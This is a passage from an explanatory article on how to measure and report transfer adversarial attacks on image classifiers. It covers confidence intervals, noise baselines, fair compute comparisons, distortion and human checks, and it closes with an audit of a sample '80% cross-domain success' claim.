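A reader can calculate the fooling rate (26% for the attack, 16% for noise), the accuracy afterwards (64% and 66%), the conditional success rate (14.3% and 8.6%) and the accuracy drop from these rows. Calculating targeted success also requires the number of photographs that receive the chosen label. For a detector, the evaluator can publish mAP along with the numbers of missed objects and false alarms at a stated confidence level. If the model answers in sentences, the evaluator can publish the answers.

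Long reports take time and space, but parts of them need little extra computation. The evaluator can save the counts without running anything more, because the usual measures already require the clean and attacked predictions. A noise baseline takes one more pass over the test images, which is little computation compared with training a generator. An overlap audit takes real work, and authors who can't do one can write "unknown". They can also keep a single headline number, which can make many attacks easier to compare, as long as everyone in the comparison uses the same formula.

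### How certain the number is

The 6-point accuracy drop in the bird example comes from 1,000 photographs, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different figure. Only the 140 photographs that switched between right and wrong contribute to the drop. With b for right to wrong, c for wrong to right and N for the total, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N = √(140 − 3.6)/1,000 = 1.17 points.

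The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the drop is 6.0 ± 2.3 points. The interval would widen to ±4.1 points if an evaluator treated the clean and attacked results as independent samples, ignoring that both sets show the same photographs.

The McNemar test uses the same 140 photographs to check whether the drop could be due to chance. If the attack had no overall effect on accuracy, we would expect about 70 photographs to switch in each direction. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 3,600/140, or 25.7. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 25.7 less than once in a million.

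This result compares the attack with clean photographs, and the comparison with noise may be less clear. Suppose 70 photographs are classified correctly under noise but wrongly under the attack, and 50 are classified correctly under the attack but wrongly under noise. Accuracy is then 2.0 points lower under the attack than under noise, with an interval of ±2.1, and the test statistic is only 3.3. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the attack lowers accuracy more than noise does.

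The conditional success rate can show the difference between the attack and noise more clearly. Suppose that of the 700 photographs the classifier first labelled correctly, it mislabels 65 only under the attack and 25 only under noise. The attack's rate is then 5.7 points higher than that of noise, with an interval of ±2.6 points. Accuracy understates this difference because the attack also corrects more wrong answers than noise does. The evaluator should choose the main measure before seeing the results, since picking the clearer one afterwards overstates the evidence.

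The two rows of counts don't show which photographs changed under both disturbances, so a reader can't use them to run either comparison with noise. For those comparisons, the evaluator has to publish the predictions for each photograph. A file with the true label and the clean, noise and attack predictions for 1,000 photographs would take only a few kilobytes.

All these intervals treat the source model, the trained generator and the target as fixed, so they cover only the variation from the choice of photographs. Zhang and colleagues' results also shifted when they retrained the generator from another random start, and shifted much more when they changed the source model. Testing on more photographs would not reduce either kind of variation.

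The evaluator has to repeat the training to measure how much results vary between runs. If five runs lower accuracy by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, the average drop is 6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.0 points. Each run uses the same 1,000 photographs, so the five runs should not be counted as a test on 5,000. A claim about ImageNet source models in general requires results from several source models, because the evaluator can't estimate how much they differ from only one.

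### Comparing attacks fairly

Several studies have rerun published attacks under common conditions. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16. Some attacks compute each step from several randomly transformed copies of the photograph, and earlier comparisons often gave some attacks more copies than others. When Zhao and colleagues gave five of these attacks five copies each, the earliest, DI, which resizes and pads the copies, did best on every target. With ResNet-50 as the source and Inception-v3 as the target, DI succeeded on 69.8% of photographs and Admix, which appeared two years later, on 53.4%. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have come from extra computation.

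Using identical settings for every attack can also make a comparison unfair. Attacks that carry momentum from one step to the next stopped improving within 10 steps, and further steps sometimes weakened them. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran these attacks for 10 steps and most other step-by-step attacks for 50. A good comparison gives each attack enough steps to reach its best result and reports how much computation it used, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also recommends.

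Zhao and colleagues' results also show why the clean score must be reported beside the success rate. They selected photographs that four ordinary classifiers labelled correctly, but the defended targets misclassified some of these even without an attack. Their success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, including those on photographs the target already got wrong. The table shows two attacks on three defended targets. FD∞ and AT2 are classifiers trained on adversarial images, and NRP is a network designed to remove the perturbation before classification.

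| Target | Clean error rate | "Success" of projected gradient descent | "Success" of GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD∞ | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| AT2 | 56.8% | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 2.0% |

Projected gradient descent has no net effect on the accuracy of FD∞, although its reported success rate is 18.6%. On AT2, its reported success rate is 61.2%, but accuracy falls by only 4.4 points. With NRP, photographs altered by GAP produce fewer errors than clean ones, probably because NRP learned to remove smooth perturbations of that kind and slightly damages clean photographs. Readers can make these comparisons only because the paper gives the clean accuracies.

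The choice of target can change which attack looks best. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet classifiers of four types, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They defined "fooling rate" as the share of images fooling the source that also fool the target. With ResNet-50 as the source, the LinBP attack had a fooling rate of 91.5% on the convolutional network VGG-16, compared with 85.4% for the SGM attack. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, SGM had the higher rate, at 13.4% compared with 9.5%.

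Yu and colleagues also counted the images that fooled all 18 classifiers, including the source. The best combination of attack and source produced such images only 5.6% of the time, so a high success rate on one classifier is weak evidence about the others. They had selected photographs that all seven source models labelled correctly. The other 11 targets may have mislabelled some of these before the attack, which would raise the success rates measured on those targets.

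Including the source model in an average can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* averages the success of targeted attacks over 13 models, one of which is the source, ResNet-50. The table compares two of these attacks with and without ResNet-50 in the average.

| Attack | Success on the source | Published average, 13 models | Average without the source |
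|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| IDAA | 34.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |

SU looks better in the published average, but IDAA transfers nearly twice as well to the other 12 models.

### Success rate and the size of the change

A success rate is also hard to interpret without the distortion, meaning how much the attack changed the image. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon) gives the example of an attacker who uses a robust source model against a weak target. The attack has to make large changes to fool the source, and changes that large would fool the weak target even if they pointed in a poor direction. The high success rate then reflects the size of the changes more than the usefulness of the source.

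To separate the two, Maho and colleagues kept the direction of each perturbation and found the smallest strength at which it fooled the target. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value. They then compared the transferred attack with a direct attack on the target and with an attack that used up to 2,000 queries instead of a source model. If these need average distortions of T, D and Q respectively, the score is

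(Q − T)/(Q − D).

A score of 1 means the transferred attack is as efficient as the direct one, 0 means it is only as efficient as the query attack, and a negative score means it is less efficient than the query attack. If D is 1, Q is 10 and T is 7, the score is 3/9, or 0.33.

The test covered 48 ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all of them labelled correctly. For one target, the direct attack reached 50% success at a distortion of 0.19, while the query attack needed 9.7. An attacker who picked a source for that target at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack. Even with the best single source for each target, the average score stayed below 0.5. Transfer looks weak in these results, but the query attack had the advantage of 2,000 queries. Maho and colleagues also gave the transferred attack an advantage by assuming the attacker knew exactly how strong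 to make each perturbation, which a real attacker would need a few queries to find out.

The budget is only a rough guide to distortion. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack a budget of 16, but the published signal-to-noise ratios imply a root mean square change of about 10 for projected gradient descent, about 15 for the attack from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, and about 16 for the attack from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. The two cross-domain attacks therefore pushed most pixel values close to the limit. Noise spread evenly between −16 and 16 has a root mean square of 9.2, so it would be a weak baseline for either of them.

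An evaluator can show the effect of distortion by scaling each finished perturbation to a quarter, a half and three quarters of its strength and testing each version. If half strength does nearly as much damage as full strength, the perturbation's direction matters more than its size. The evaluator should test noise at the same strengths.

All four studies used source and target models that share ImageNet's classes. Zhao and colleagues say transfer between datasets is outside their scope, and the 2026 review discusses it but doesn't benchmark it. Their rankings of attacks may therefore not hold for a bird classifier. Their advice about compute, clean scores, varied targets and distortion does carry over, because it doesn't depend on the source's predictions. Maho and colleagues' score also carries over, because it requires true labels only for the target. Measures and selection rules that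 require the source to label the photograph correctly first do not.

### Checking that the picture still shows its subject

If an attack turns a picture of a gull into grey noise, the classifier's wrong answer isn't evidence of a weakness, because no person could identify the gull either. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* shows how a mistake about scale can cause this. The source model, Inception-v3, takes pixel values between −1 and 1, so an attack with ε = 8 on that scale could change any pixel to any value. The average largest change was 1.99 out of a possible 2. The images became noise, and all of those that fooled the source also fooled VGG-19 and ResNet-50. With ε converted to the model's scale, the transfer rates fell to 19% and 14%. One version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which produced mostly blank images, had transfer rates of 97% to 100%.

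Attacks without a pixel limit need a more careful check. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts such an attack as successful if the model labeled the original picture correctly but gives the altered one a different label, while people still give the altered picture its original label and find it about as natural as an unaltered one.

Fazlija and colleagues measured how natural altered photographs looked by asking 346 people to rate 50 real and 50 altered photographs each, from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). Each person saw altered photographs from one of six attacks, which either recoloured photographs or changed them with an image-generating model. None of the six attacks passed the study's test, which required an average rating within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs and enough data to rule out a larger gap.

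NCF, a recolouring attack, had the highest success rate, fooling the classifier on 92.2% of photographs, but it also had the widest gap between ratings of its pictures and real ones. Human raters gave its pictures an average of −1.69, compared with 1.03 for real ones. AdvPP came closest to looking natural, with an average of −0.52 compared with 0.59 for real pictures, but it fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of photographs. NCF ranked best of the six attacks on automatic image-quality scores taken together, so these scores are a poor substitute for human raters here.

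These ratings don't show whether people could still recognise the subject. A lizard with bright red patches looks edited but is still clearly a lizard. An evaluator can check this by showing people a random sample of the successful pictures, without the originals, and asking them to choose from the target model's labels. Gull species can differ in details as small as the markings on the bill, so the bird test needs raters who know birds. Raters should also label some clean photographs to show how often they make mistakes without an attack.

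Suppose the raters recognise every clean bird but only 90% of the successful altered ones. Counting only pictures that still show their species then lowers the conditional success rate from 14.3% to about 12.9%. For a budget of 10, checking a small sample will usually be enough. A full rating study costs more, about £215 per attack according to Fazlija and colleagues.

### Auditing a claim of "80% cross-domain success"

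Suppose an abstract claims "80% cross-domain success" for an attack built on an ImageNet classifier. A reader interested in birds looks through the paper for details.

| Question | What the paper reports | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What does the 80% count? | Wrong answers after the attack, out of all images | Reduces it |
| Is it an average? | Yes: food 93%, flowers 89%, birds 58% | Reduces it for birds |
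| How accurate was the bird classifier before the attack? | 70%, falling to 42% | Reduces it |
| How many tries did the attacker get? | One per photograph, with no queries | Confirms it |
| What did random noise do? | Lowered accuracy to 64% | Confirms a real effect |
| Did the target start from ImageNet weights? | Not stated | Leaves it undecided |
| Do the altered pictures still show birds? | Four examples, with a budget of 16 | Leaves it undecided |

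The 58% error rate on birds includes the 30% that the classifier got wrong on clean photographs, so accuracy dropped by 28 points. Noise accounts for 6 of these, which leaves 22 points for the attack. If the test used 1,000 photographs, the interval around the 22 points is at most ±5.9 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Readers can calculate this limit from the published accuracies alone.

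The headline claim would have been much stronger if the 80% had been a fooling rate for the bird classifier alone. The classifier got only 30% of the photographs wrong at the start, so at least 50% of all photographs would have gone from right to wrong. The conditional success rate would then be at least 71% (50/70).

The attack could also have been weaker. If the attacker had five tries per photograph and the tries succeeded independently, a success rate of only 27.5% per try would be enough to reach 80%. Tries are rarely independent, as NAT's results showed, so the single-try rate would probably be higher, but the reader couldn't tell how much higher without seeing it.

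The authors could settle the two undecided questions by providing the target's training records, which would show whether it started from ImageNet weights, and the altered images, so that someone could check the birds. Until then, the paper supports the narrower claim that, with one try per photograph and a budget of 16, the attack lowered one bird classifier's accuracy from 70% to 42%, while random noise lowered it to 64%.
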